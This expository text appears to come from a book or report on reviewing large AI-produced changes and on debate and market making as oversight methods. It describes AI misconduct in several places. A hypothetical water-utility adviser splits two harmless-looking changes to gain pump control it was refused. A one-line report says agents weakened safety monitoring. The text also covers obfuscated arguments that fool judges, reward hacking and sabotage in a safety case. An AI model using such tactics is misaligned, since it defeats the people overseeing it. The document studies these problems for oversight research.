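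The change added 1,009,272 lines. The reviewers in the arcade game experiment took about 14 minutes per 100 lines and missed over half of the planted defects. At that pace, one person would need about 2,330 hours to read the new Bun, which is more than a year of full-time work.

Sumner decided against converting Bun gradually because that would have added temporary code. The project therefore had to decide on the whole translation at once, but the code was checked in pieces. Up to 64 copies of Claude worked at the same time. After one copy wrote a piece, two others looked for faults in it. They saw only the change, without the writer's reasoning, and were told to assume it was wrong. Sumner tried the process on three files before starting on all 1,448, and compared a lot of the new code with the old himself.

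Sumner relied mainly on Bun's existing tests. A test runs a program on some input and compares the result with the right answer. Bun's tests are written in TypeScript, a variant of JavaScript, so they could run unchanged on either version. On one Linux system they make nearly 1.4 million comparisons. Sumner merged the translation once every test passed on all six types of computer that Bun supports, with none deleted or skipped.

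These were unusually good conditions for testing, because the old version's behavior already defined what the new one should do. A team adding a new feature has to decide what the correct results are, and may leave out the case that matters.

Andrew Kelley, who created Zig, asks in *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite* (2026) why anyone should trust the tests to catch the bugs in a million new lines if they had missed so many in the old code. Passing the tests shows that the two versions agree on the behavior the tests check. A mistake that both versions share will pass, and so will a new mistake in behavior the tests don't check. Sumner also had Rust's automatic checks, but about 4% of the code is in sections where Rust allows operations it can't check. The AI reviewers caught many real bugs, so Kelley is unfair to call the code "unreviewed", but no person had read all of it before Sumner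 merged it.

Sumner later counted 19 bugs that the translation had introduced, all since fixed. One printed the name of the program oxfmt as "oxfmtr". Another broke a tool for updating web pages as programmers edit them, because an instruction that worked in the developers' own version disappeared from the version for users. But the new version also fixed 128 bugs in the old one.

After the code was merged, the new version reached users gradually. Claude Code began using it in June, which Willison (2026), a programmer and blogger, confirmed by inspecting his own copy. Prisma, a company that hosts applications, had suffered memory leaks and connection failures with the old version, and found them gone when it tested the new one. The first stable release, *Bun 1.4*, followed in August. Those three months of use could reveal faults that the tests had missed, and anyone who preferred the old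 version could keep it.

### xz Utils: years of useful work before a back door

Tests and trial use are much better at finding accidental flaws than ones someone has deliberately hidden. In 2024 a contributor planted a back door (a secret means of access) in xz Utils, a set of free file-compression tools that most versions of Linux include.

Lasse Collin, a volunteer, had maintained xz Utils for years with little help. In late 2021 somebody using the name Jia Tan began sending in improvements, mostly small and useful, which Collin could judge one at a time. In 2022 other accounts complained that the project was moving too slowly and pressed Collin to share the work. Many observers now suspect those accounts belonged to the same operation. By early 2023 Jia Tan could add changes directly and was soon preparing official releases.

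Jia Tan had a public record of hundreds of changes, nearly all of them ordinary maintenance, and was polite and answered questions. Reviewers couldn't see who Jia Tan was or what the work was for. Each useful change gave them a reason to check the next one less closely, although it was no evidence of what the next one would contain. After becoming a maintainer, Jia Tan was both proposing and reviewing changes.

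The first release with the back door came out in February 2024. About five weeks later Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, noticed that remote logins on a test computer were using too much processing power and taking about half a second longer than usual. He traced the problem to the back door and announced it publicly on 29 March. By then it had reached test versions of Debian, Fedora and other Linux systems, but few of the stable versions that most organisations use.

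Splitting would not have helped, because the contributions already came in pieces. Freund wasn't reviewing xz Utils when he found the back door. He noticed that logins on the running system were slower than usual, and if they hadn't been, the back door might have spread much further.

Routine work can also weaken a safeguard without anyone planning an attack. OpenAI reported in October 2026 that its agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken safety monitoring.

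### Flaws that appear only in combination

Harms, like savings, can depend on how the parts combine, so even an honest author and a careful reviewer can miss a flaw that isn't in any one piece.

Suppose the water utility rejects the remote-control link but keeps the AI adviser, which later submits two small software changes. The first gives the adviser a connection for reading pump data. The second lets the pumps accept settings from any program already connected to them, so that engineers don't have to log in twice. The first change seems safe because the adviser can only read data, and the second seems safe because only the engineers' programs are connected. Together they let the adviser operate the pumps, which the utility had refused to allow.

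The adviser may not have intended this. But an author who wanted the link could get it this way, much as Câmara and Eguia's proposer splits up policies to get them past the voters.

One of the faults in the new Bun also came from two pieces of code in combination. Bun keeps a list of long file names, and the old code contained a small counting mistake that mattered only when the list was nearly full. That was almost impossible, because the list had room for 8.4 million names. Claude copied the mistake, but elsewhere it used a temporary figure that cut the list's capacity to 270,272. Some real projects reached that limit, and Bun crashed. A reviewer comparing the faulty line with the original would have missed the problem, because the two lines matched.

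Checking every combination of pieces is rarely possible. Bun's 1,448 translated files make more than a million pairs, and some flaws appear only when three or more pieces are combined. Whole-program tests cover many combinations at once, but only those the tests happen to use. According to its documentation, Miri, a Rust tool that looks for memory errors, can show that a particular run went wrong but can't guarantee that a piece of code is safe in combination with other safe code.

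Splitting can even lead reviewers to blame the wrong piece. The search that Jiang and colleagues used finds the first piece whose addition makes a test fail. If the utility adds the adviser's connection and the change to the pumps one at a time, the search identifies whichever it added second. Removing either one would fix the problem, but neither is faulty by itself.

After reviewing the pieces, the utility therefore needs to review the whole separately. It can list which programs and people can operate the pumps once all the changes are in place and compare that with the earlier list, without rereading every line. It has to do this each time, even when changes arrive months apart, because the second change may look harmless to a reviewer who has never heard of the first.

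## Debate: narrowing a dispute to one claim a person can check

A reviewer who can't read a million lines of code could ask a second AI system to point to the worst problem in them. *Debate* is an oversight method based on this idea. Two AI systems argue opposite sides before a human judge, and each tries to narrow the argument to a point that the judge can check. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed it as a way to train AI systems for work that people can't judge unaided.

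### How the game works

A debate has five steps:

1. Both debaters see a question.
2. Each states an answer, and they may give the same one.
3. They take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. A human judge reads the exchange and decides which debater gave the most true and useful information.
5. The winner gains exactly what the loser loses, so neither benefits from going easy on the other.

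The debaters learn from the results of many such games. After training, people can ask a debater for its answer without holding a debate.

Irving and colleagues hope that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If so, the debaters will learn that honesty wins. They treat this as a claim to test by experiment, since it may hold for some questions and judges but not others.

The main example is a choice of holiday. Alice answers "Alaska" and Bob answers "Bali", which sounds warmer. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an express service takes only two weeks. A judge who stopped listening after Bob's first answer would miss the passport problem, and one who stopped after Alice's objection would miss the express service. The debate therefore continues until one side can say nothing more to change the judge's mind.

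Neither debater mentions Bali's beaches or Alaska's pleasant summers. A full comparison would branch into hundreds of points and replies, but the debate follows only one path through them. The judge can rely on that path if both debaters are good enough to choose their strongest reply each time. If Bob can answer the passport objection, Alice's other objections to Bali were presumably weaker. Alice can't switch to Hawaii halfway through, because doing so would concede that Bali was better than Alaska.

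### Why a short debate can settle a long question

A debate can save the judge a lot of work, as an example about counting shows. Suppose Alice says how many prime numbers there are below a trillion, and Bob thinks her total is wrong. Alice must then say how many are in the lower half of the range, and subtracting that from her total gives the number in the upper half. If the total is wrong, the count for at least one half must also be wrong, and Bob says which. Alice divides that half in the same way. After about 40 rounds they disagree about a single number, and the judge tests whether it is prime. The judge does only that test and some addition and subtraction, without counting the primes.

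Complexity theory, the study of how hard problems are to compute, generalizes this. A judge counts as fast if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. A fast judge working alone can solve the problems in a class known as P. If an AI system supplies a solution for the judge to check, like a completed sudoku, the judge can handle the problems in NP. Irving and colleagues proved that with two debaters and enough turns, the judge can handle those in PSPACE, which contains every problem a computer could solve with a modest amount of memory and unlimited time. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) examines how little of an argument the judge has to inspect.

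The proof assumes that both debaters play perfectly, however much computing that takes, and that the judge never makes a mistake about the small claim at the end. Irving and colleagues call the result an analogy and don't expect real AI systems to solve everything in PSPACE. In the example about counting primes, Bob has to know which half is wrong, so he must be able to count the primes too.

### Debating the water utility's package

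The adviser's case for adopting the pump schedule and the remote-control link together holds only if the schedule saves as much as the adviser says, the link is safe enough, and the schedule needs the link. Each of these claims depends on further claims, so together they form a tree.

Suppose Alice defends the package and Bob disputes the claim that the schedule needs the link. Alice says that operators couldn't adjust the pumps quickly enough by hand, because the storage tank would run dry 20 minutes after a rise in demand. Bob replies that the tank holds 6,000 cubic metres and that Alice's figure is based on 600. If the town draws 30 cubic metres a minute, the water would last 200 minutes, easily long enough for an operator to act. The judge can now settle the dispute by having someone measure the tank.

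If Bob is right, Alice has lost the argument about whether the schedule needs the link. The tank's size doesn't prove that a schedule without the link would save the full £4.0m. But Alice had every reason to choose the best argument available, so the judge can infer that the others were worse, though how reliable this inference is depends on Alice's skill and knowledge.

#### A correct verdict on the wrong question

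A debate can reach the right verdict and still leave the utility with the link. Suppose the parts are separable, the link has a 1% yearly chance of failure, and the question is whether to adopt the package or do nothing. Alice should win, because the package is worth £3.3m a year. Bob can prove that the link loses £0.7m a year, but this won't change the verdict, because the package is still better than doing nothing.

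The original game avoids this by letting debaters choose their own answers. Asked what the utility should do about its pumps, Bob can propose the schedule without the link, a plan worth £4.0m, just as he proposed Bali in reply to Alaska. If the schedule does need the link, Bob's version is worth only £1.0m and Alice's package rightly wins.

Debate could save the judge a lot of work on larger packages. Irving and colleagues point out that if the judge can say which of two destinations is better, a perfectly played debate finds the best destination after one answer from each side. A proposal with ten dependent components has 1,023 possible versions, but the judge would only have to compare the two that the debaters put forward, though the debaters would still have to search the rest.

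The utility could also debate each part in turn, but it would have to specify in each question which other parts it was adopting, because the link's value may depend on the schedule.

Under the game's rules, a debater wins by refuting any one of the opponent's arguments, even if the others survive. This is sensible when every step of an argument is necessary. But when the parts of a package can be separated, the rule would let Bob defeat a good schedule by proving that the link is dangerous.

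In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano describe a related problem from their 2020 tests of debate with people on both sides. A dishonest debater could make several true claims that were misleading together. The opponent had to choose one claim to attack, but none was false. Barnes and Christiano added a question to each round about which answer was better, given everything both sides had said. In the water example, the adviser could truthfully say that the package saves £4.3m a year and that its schedule uses the link. Bob could use the extra question to object that neither fact shows the link is necessary.

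Even then, a debater could select accurate evidence that settles today's question correctly and also influences the judge's later decisions. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* distinguishes honesty about the claim under debate from the safety of the whole interaction. For example, an adviser could argue honestly for its schedule and still leave the utility's managers too confident in remote control.

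### Arguments too long to find the flaw in

Barnes and Christiano used physics problems in their experiments. The first judges, recruited online, were often inattentive or reasoned poorly. The researchers then accepted only people who answered all five critical-reasoning questions correctly and got at least one easy physics question wrong, so that the problems would still be hard for them.

A more serious problem remained even with better judges and rules. A dishonest debater could make an *obfuscated argument*, which has so many steps that even an expert who knows it is flawed can't find the flaw.

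Such arguments are easy to construct. Suppose a debater must defend a false conclusion. The debater picks a statement that neither side can confirm and makes two claims: that the statement is true, and that the conclusion follows if it is. One of these must be wrong, but the opponent doesn't know which. The debater then defends each claim in the same way, which produces four claims with one error among them. After ten rounds there are 1,024 claims, and only one is false.

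Barnes and Christiano also give an example from cryptography that uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number whose factors nobody knew at the time. An honest debater can use a mathematical test to show that the number has factors without finding them. A dishonest debater picks a large number X and claims that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X and none above it. At least one of these claims must be false, but the honest debater can't say which without finding a factor.

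The judge can't easily tell the two sides apart. Every step the judge checks in the honest argument is correct, and so is almost every step in the dishonest one. In both cases, one debater says errors are unlikely, and the other says there must be one somewhere. In this example the honest debater might persuade the judge that factoring is the harder problem, but Barnes and Christiano found no such clue in the physics debates. Some honest arguments there also had about 30 claims with less than half the argument written out, and the judge often had to be at least 99% sure of a claim to side with the honest debater.

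The link's safety is especially open to this kind of argument. Suppose the adviser lists 300 ways the link could fail and puts each at one in 100,000 a year, for a total of 0.3%, the link's break-even probability. If one of those probabilities is really 1%, the link is a bad investment. A judge with time to check ten of the 300 at random has about a 3% chance of including the wrong estimate in the sample. Bob may be certain from experience with similar systems that the total is too low, and still be unable to say which estimate is wrong.

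Expert knowledge often takes this form. Barnes and Christiano note that experts can be justifiably confident about far more than they could prove step by step to a layperson. They conclude that a judge should trust a long argument only if random checks would probably find a single flaw, or if it would take many flaws to overturn the conclusion. The argument for the pump schedule's saving meets the second condition, because a few misread meters would hardly change the result of a trial lasting several months, but the argument for the link's safety meets neither.

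### Prover-estimator debate

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changed the rules so that the critic no longer has to find the flaw. One debater, the *prover*, gives an answer and breaks the case for it into a few smaller claims. The other, the *estimator*, says how likely each claim is to be true. The prover then picks a claim whose probability looks wrong and says whether it is too high or too low. They repeat the process with that claim until they reach one that a person can judge.

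The prover is rewarded in proportion to the estimator's error if it named the direction of the error correctly, and loses the same amount if it named the wrong direction. The estimator's score is always the opposite of the prover's. Before the last round, the protocol measures error by checking whether the estimator's probabilities are consistent from one round to the next. In the last round, it compares the estimate with the person's judgment.

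Suppose the prover gives an obfuscated argument with ten claims, exactly one of which is false, and neither side knows which. The estimator can say that each claim is 90% likely to be true and that the conclusion is false. The prover must then dispute one of the 90% estimates. It will probably pick a true claim, for which the estimate was only 10 percentage points too low. If the prover hides the flaw among ten more claims in the next round, the error shrinks to about one point, so the prover gains almost nothing from a flaw that neither side can find.

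#### When small doubts add up

The estimator can use the same strategy against an honest prover. If an argument depends on 300 steps and the estimator gives each an independent 99% chance of being correct, those estimates make the conclusion only about 5% likely. The prover may know that every step is correct, but disputing any one of them can gain it only one percentage point on that step.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues deal with this by requiring *stability*. Let ε be the largest probability with which anyone changes the answer to each smaller claim. An argument is ρ-stable if, for every ε,

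chance that the conclusion changes ≤ ρ × ε

A low ρ means that small doubts about the claims can cause only small doubts about the conclusion.

Their example is a drug that two-thirds of published studies support. A critic must overturn a quarter of the favourable studies (a sixth of all studies) to remove the majority. If the critic picks that quarter at random, each favourable study has a 25% chance of changing, and the majority disappears every time. The argument therefore has ρ = 4, however many studies there are.

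An argument that needs every step to be right is much less stable. If it has 300 steps and a critic overturns one at random, each step has a one in 300 chance of changing, but the conclusion always fails, so ρ = 300. The case for the link's safety is close to this if a single bad estimate can ruin it.

A proposer can sometimes fix this by changing the design. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that the author of a software change could supply overlapping tests, so that the case for the change doesn't depend on any single test. Similarly, the water adviser could add a mechanical valve that limits the pressure whatever the software does. Many software faults would then cause damage only if the valve also failed.

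#### What the theorem guarantees

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest prover can earn at least a certain average reward against any estimator, provided its argument is stable and it can answer every smaller claim in that argument. They also prove that, for any prover, some estimator can hold the average reward to about that amount times the share of questions the prover answers correctly. The estimator needs more computing power than the prover, but not vastly more. If training leads both sides to their best strategies, the prover should therefore answer nearly every question correctly.

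These guarantees are averages over many questions, so they don't rule out a mistake on a particular one. They also hold only if people judge the final claims correctly. The computation the estimator needs grows exponentially with the number of claims in each round, so the prover has to present only a few at a time.

If the prover has only an unstable argument, the method rejects it, even if it is correct. In the water example, the utility would go without a safe link and lose £0.3m a year, or £3.3m if the schedule needs it. That is a reasonable price for avoiding a £100m failure, but a method that rejected most correct proposals would be little use.

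The first version of the paper defined stability incorrectly, which caused an error in its main theorem. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found and fixed the error, and the corrected version is from July 2026.

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) develops a related method that can accept less stable arguments if the judge runs more debates. Each debate catches a wrong answer with probability 1/ρ^*d*, where *d* is the number of levels in the argument. With three levels and ρ = 4, the probability is one in 64, so about 190 debates would give a 95% chance of catching the error. With ρ = 10, it would take about 3,000.

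Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, were the first to train language models with prover-estimator debate. They used questions about long reading passages and started both debaters from a model with about a billion parameters, tiny by 2026 standards. The models learned to exploit weaknesses in the estimator or settled into uninformative arguments, and sometimes the estimator didn't produce a valid probability. Guan and Hou attribute the failure to a mismatch between the theory and the way models learn, and say that scale alone doesn't explain it. But such a small model may be unable to play the game at all, and they trained the estimator directly on correct answers to the smaller claims, which the original game doesn't do. Their experiment shows that the theorem doesn't make training easy, but it is weak evidence about whether a capable model would fail.

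### Experiments from 2018 to 2024

Irving and colleagues first tested debate on pictures of handwritten digits. The judge was an image-recognition program that saw only six pixels. One debater argued for the correct digit and the other for a wrong one, and they took turns choosing which pixels to reveal. The judge identified 59.4% of digits from random pixels and 88.9% when the debaters chose them. With four pixels, the figures were 48.2% and 85.2%. The debaters couldn't lie about the pixels, which gave the honest debater an advantage they may not have in ordinary conversation.

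Researchers then tested debate on reading comprehension. In 2022, Parrish and colleagues found that debates of one or two turns didn't significantly help people answer questions about a story. Michael and colleagues got better results in 2023, and *Empirical Progress on Debate* describes their design. The debaters had read a story of 5,000 to 8,000 words that the judge had not read, and they could show the judge verified quotations from it. The researchers compared debate with *consultancy*, in which a single adviser argues for an answer that is wrong half the time. Judges did better with debate than with consultancy when skilled people debated, but not when GPT-4 did.

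Khan and colleagues found in 2024 that debates between AI models could also help a judge who hadn't seen the story. Later that year, Kenton and colleagues tested tasks in which the judge could see everything the debaters saw, and debate didn't consistently beat letting the judge answer directly. Some of the earlier benefit probably came from debaters finding the right passage to quote. In the water example, the judge can check the size of the tank once somebody points to it, as with a quoted passage, but can't look up the link's true failure rate because no document contains it.

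Until 2024, researchers had mostly tested models that weren't trained to debate, and one attempt to train them hadn't significantly improved judges' accuracy. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reported the first significant improvement.

### Human judges in 2025 and 2026

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) tested whether debate can change the minds of judges who start with the wrong belief, using factual claims about COVID-19. Human judges reached 70.1% accuracy with debate, significantly better than with a single adviser. The largest improvement, 15.2%, was among judges who already held mainstream views, so debate helped less with the mistaken beliefs it was most needed to correct.

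*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester et al., 2026) reports five experiments with 507 people in total. The questions covered ten little-known scientific and technological topics, such as mirror life, and each question had one true and one false answer. The researchers made sure that about half the judges began with a false belief about the topic. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 then argued for opposing answers, with three turns of up to 100 words each.

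Judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% afterwards. With a single adviser, it fell from 51.3% to 48.8%. These results are encouraging for debate, but 57.6% is not much better than the 50% expected from guessing. The percentages imply that about 90 people judged debates, which gives the final figure a margin of error of about 10 points. Both the lead over guessing and the nine-point gap between debate and the single adviser could therefore be due to chance.

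Combining several judges' votes, giving more weight to confident ones, raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%. Letting judges discuss the debate did not improve accuracy. Judges who were at least 75% confident after a debate were right 74% of the time, so a reviewer could accept confident verdicts and investigate the rest.

Style can also sway a verdict. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, showed 369 people debates about detective stories, in which one side accused the culprit and the other an innocent suspect. In most of the debates, the researchers had rewritten one side's arguments to use jargon, extra length, logical fallacies or repeated appeals to an early impression. Each person judged one debate and earned a small bonus for naming the culprit.

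These changes moved verdicts towards the rewritten side by an average of 8.6 percentage points (uncertainty range 2.9 to 14.2), whether or not that side was right. The study was too small to show which technique worked. Liu and colleagues kept only rewritten debates that had changed at least one AI judge's verdict, so a typical attempt at persuasion might have less effect. But training a debater on thousands of verdicts would select for effective techniques in much the same way.

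### AI models as judges

People are too slow to judge every debate in training, so developers would probably use AI judges for most of them. Carro and colleagues had several models judge the same debates. The table shows how often each model was right.

| Judge | Before the debate | After the debate |
|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
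| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Among the models, only GPT-5.2's improvement and Gemma's decline were statistically significant. Most of the models already had the right answers, so a debate had little to correct. When the researchers instructed half of the judges to hold false beliefs, Gemini 2.5 Pro improved from 50.3% to 60.1% and GPT-4o from 53.8% to 60.9%. The paper's title therefore slightly overstates the case against AI judges. In the 2025 experiment on COVID-19, models playing particular people judged debates more accurately than the people did, at 78.5% against 70.1%.

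When panels of identical models discussed a debate, judges in the minority tended to adopt the majority's view, and did so more often when they had been right than when they had been wrong. Seven-judge panels drawn from a mix of five models improved from 58.3% to 64.3% through discussion.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested a format closer to reviewing a proposal. One model solves a programming or logic problem, a second model, the critic, agrees or disagrees with the solution, and a weaker model judges whether it is correct. Neither debater has to defend something it believes is false. The judge's score gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong solutions. In three of the five model pairings tested, the score was 7 to 16 points higher when the judge heard from both the solver and the critic than when it heard only from the solver.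 The other two pairings showed no effect.

Debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at spotting wrong solutions and the judge checked the critic's objections. In the two pairings where debate failed, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to summarise the objections without checking them. Where debate worked, judges accepted fewer wrong solutions and rejected hardly any more right ones. A single criticism provided almost all the benefit, and further replies made no measurable difference. The explanation of when debate helps is tentative because it rests on only five pairings. In *When does debate help a weak judge?*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal later added mathematics problems and concluded that the judge must reach a minimum level of ability.

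Given these findings, the water utility could test a critic before relying on it by planting known faults in some old proposals and seeing whether the critic finds more of them than the utility's engineers do.

### Training by debate

The original proposal was to train models by debate, but researchers have only recently done this with highly capable models. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) did so at Google DeepMind, using competition-style mathematics problems, in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. *Reward hacking* is when a model learns to exploit mistakes in how a judge scores it. In the experiment by Wen and colleagues, for example, models learned to win approval for wrong answers.

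A Gemini model wrote the solutions, and a weaker Gemini model judged them without seeing the correct answers. In the debate version, the first model also learned to criticise its own solutions, and the critic gained whatever reward the solver lost. Without a critic, the solver's rewards kept rising while its accuracy eventually fell. In the debate version, the judge remained reliable for much longer and accuracy held steady.

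The model's peak accuracy on new problems was 74.7% with debate and 72.6% without. Training on the correct answers produced 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap. The improvement is small, but the stability is useful because developers who don't have the correct answers can't tell when accuracy has started to fall and they should stop training.

The result depended on limiting the critic to 150 words. In early trials without a limit, the critic wrote longer and longer objections and won almost every debate, because the judge favoured length. Kenton and colleagues think that debate training probably teaches models to fool the judge by default. They discuss a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues, in which solutions became more accurate but the critic learned to win with spurious objections. A word limit also prevents the critic from fully explaining some real faults, which take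 more than 150 words.

Bodkin and colleagues wrote in October 2026 that there was no documented case of a leading AI company using methods like debate in production.

### Nobody has tested a mixed proposal

In all of these experiments, human or AI judges chose between two answers or decided whether one answer was correct. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) is a partial exception because it used subjective questions, but none of its debates was about a proposal with a good part and a bad part.

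The programming tasks come closest to a bundled proposal, since a program may contain 100 good lines and one bad one that a critic can point to. But the judge has to reject the whole program, because it either solves the problem or doesn't. In their studies, Carro, Liu and their colleagues also assigned each debater a side, so neither could suggest a better alternative.

To test debate on bundled proposals, researchers could add one harmful part to each of a set of useful proposals. Some critics could argue only for or against the whole proposal, while others could offer an amended version. The researchers could count how often judges kept the useful part and dropped the harmful one. They would also need some proposals whose parts depend on each other, to see whether critics persuade judges to remove a necessary part.

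### A safety case built on debate

A *safety case* is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, outlined one at the UK AI Security Institute. It concerns an AI system that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it, for example by reporting false results. A developer would have to show four things:

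- Training has brought the system close to its best possible play in debates.
- A system that plays this well gives wrong or dishonest answers only rarely.
- Continued training keeps such answers rare while the system is in use.
- The setting can tolerate that many.

The first claim fails if a model deliberately avoids some good strategies in training, perhaps because it doesn't want people to learn about certain counterarguments. Buhl and colleagues say nobody knows how to rule this out. The second claim depends on avoiding obfuscated arguments, and they rely on prover-estimator debate and its stability condition to do this. It also requires people to judge the small claims reliably, which Liu and colleagues' results make harder to assume. The sketch leaves out questions that involve value judgments, such as how much risk a water utility should accept in return for lower bills.

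Buhl and colleagues don't think anyone can yet make a strong argument for safety on this basis, though they hope further research will change that. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticizes AI safety cases more broadly, because AI researchers have tended to write them to justify a system that already exists. In industries that have long used safety cases, engineers develop them throughout a system's life and use them to find and reduce hazards.

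The fourth claim is the hardest to apply to the remote-control link. In the sketch, the AI system works in a data centre with no outside connection, and the developers reset it perhaps every 12 hours. One bad answer can do only limited damage before further training corrects the fault. A pump schedule is similar, because the utility can go back to the old one if its bills rise. But the link is permanent, and a single failure would cost as much as the whole package saves in 23 years.

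## Market making: predicting what a reviewer will conclude after every argument

A debate follows one path through the arguments and ends with a person's verdict. *Market making* is an oversight method for predicting the verdict a person would reach after hearing every argument that could change their mind. Evan Hubinger, an AI alignment researcher, proposed it in *AI safety via market making* (2020). One model, the *predictor*, forecasts the person's answer. A second model, the *arguer*, looks for an argument that would make the forecast wrong. The survey *Large Language Model Alignment* (2023) treats the method as a variant of debate, although the arguer has no assigned side to defend.

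### How the training works

For a yes-or-no question, one round of training goes like this:

1. The predictor estimates how confident the person will be, at the end, that the answer is yes.
2. The arguer sees the estimate and writes the argument it expects to move it furthest, up or down.
3. The predictor reads the argument and makes a new estimate.
4. The models repeat steps 2 and 3 until the estimate stops changing or they reach a set limit.
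5. A person reads all the arguments and states a final probability that the answer is yes.

Training then adjusts each model to reduce its *loss*, a score for how badly it did. Let *p*ₜ be the prediction before argument number *t*, and *h* the person's final probability. The two losses can be written as

predictor's loss = −*h* log(*p*ₜ) − (1 − *h*) log(1 − *p*ₜ)

arguer's loss = −|*p*ₜ₊₁ − *p*ₜ|

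For every prediction, including the first, the predictor's loss is smallest when *p*ₜ equals *h*, so the predictor learns to predict the person's final answer before anyone has made an argument. The arguer's loss falls as the next prediction moves further from the current one. After the last argument there is no next prediction, so developers can use the person's own answer in its place or run the predictor once more.

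After training, developers keep the predictor and discard the arguer. They can then ask the predictor new questions without anyone having to read arguments. Hubinger doesn't expect the arguer to be much use by then, because its target keeps changing as the predictor learns to take its arguments into account.

### The comparison with a market

In a prediction market, people trade shares that pay $1 if some event happens ("yes" shares) or if it doesn't ("no" shares). Suppose yes shares cost $0.70, no shares cost $0.30, and a trader with $70 can do something that changes the event's probability. The trader could buy 100 yes shares and raise the probability to 80%, which makes them worth $80 on average. Or the trader could buy about 233 no shares and lower the probability to 60%, which makes them worth about $93. If *b* is the trader's budget, *p* the price and *q* the new probability, the expected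 profit is

*b* × (*q* − *p*) ÷ *p* on yes shares, or *b* × (*p* − *q*) ÷ (1 − *p*) on no shares

Either way, the trader earns more by moving the probability further from the price. If the price doesn't change even though traders are free to do this, it must already account for everything they could do.

In market making, the event is the person's final answer and the interference is an argument. The predictor's estimate of that answer is the price, and the arguer trades against it by making arguments that shift the estimate. A settled prediction should therefore be close to what the person would believe after hearing all the arguments, including ones nobody has made yet. The comparison is inexact because a real training run stops after a limited number of arguments.

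### From yes-or-no to open questions

A bare probability is of limited use without an explanation, especially as the predictor will get some answers wrong. Hubinger therefore extends the method to open questions. The predictor gives a probability to each answer that the person might write, much as a language model gives a probability to each possible next word. Its loss is now

−log(probability it gave to the person's actual answer)

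With natural logarithms, that is 0.22 if the predictor gave the answer an 80% chance and 2.30 if it gave a 10% chance. The arguer does well when the old probabilities are a poor forecast of the new ones.

Hubinger expects market making to consider a wider range of arguments than debate, which considers the best arguments for only two answers. But an argument counts if it is convincing, whether or not it is true, and Hubinger accepts that people may find some false arguments more persuasive than any true one.

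### The water utility's package in three rounds

Suppose a manager at the water utility must choose between adopting the adviser's whole package and doing nothing. The pump schedule works equally well without the remote-control link, and the link has a 1% chance of failing each year. The predictor is early in training, so it can't yet anticipate the arguments. The probabilities are invented.

| Round | Prediction | Argument | Next prediction | Arguer's gain |
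|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | One failure of the link would cost £100m | 35% | 35 points |
| 2 | 35% | The schedule saved £4.0m in a trial, so the package is worth having unless the link's yearly risk exceeds 4.3% | 85% | 50 points |
| 3 | 85% | The link is permanent, so the risk builds up | 80% | 5 points |

The last figure in the fourth column is the manager's own answer. The predictor's losses for the three rounds are 0.53, 0.93 and 0.51. The lowest possible loss in each round is 0.50, which it would get by predicting 80%. Training pushes all three predictions towards 80%.

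The manager's answer is reasonable, since the package is worth £3.3m a year more than doing nothing. But suppose the manager considers each part in turn, with three new arguments about each.

| Question | First prediction | After argument 1 | After argument 2 | Manager's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adopt the schedule without the link? | 75% | 60% | 95% | 97% |
| Add the link to it? | 60% | 25% | 55% | 15% |

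On the schedule, the arguer points out that the trial missed the summer peak, then that bills fell as promised, then that the utility can always go back to the old schedule. On the link, it first says the link saves only £0.3m a year. It then cites the adviser's claim that the schedule would save just £1.0m without remote control. Finally, it cites the £4.0m saved in the trial without the link.

The manager wants the schedule and would refuse the link, but nobody could tell this from the single figure of 80%, because a manager who liked both parts fairly well might give the same answer. From the separate answers, the chance that the manager would choose both parts is 97% × 15%, or about 15%. The package got 80% because the only alternative was to do nothing.

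Asking about the package also gives the arguer less reason to investigate the link, as bundling did for the utility's engineers. If the arguer finds evidence that the yearly chance of failure is 2% instead of 0.2%, the package is still worth accepting, so the prediction doesn't move and the arguer gains nothing. The same evidence could reverse the answer to a question about the link alone.

It can also help to ask the predictor an open question that covers everything the utility might do about its pumps. The predictor might start with a 70% chance that the manager picks the package, 20% for the schedule alone and 10% for neither. After the arguer mentions the trial without the link, those might become 15%, 80% and 5%. This works for the same reason as letting a debater propose an amended package.

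None of this helps when nobody can find evidence about the link. Suppose the manager will accept a link unless somebody shows that it is dangerous. Whether the true chance of failure is 0.1%, or 2% with no records to show it, the arguer has nothing alarming to report and the prediction settles at the same figure. A more cautious manager, who refuses any link that nobody has shown to be safe, would also give the same answer in both cases. That is a better policy for a permanent link, but the prediction would reflect only the manager's caution.

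### Adding up a long list

Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, objected in the comments on Hubinger's post that market making would need a much longer transcript than debate. Shah gave the example of adding up a long list of numbers when each argument may refer to only two numbers and state their sum.

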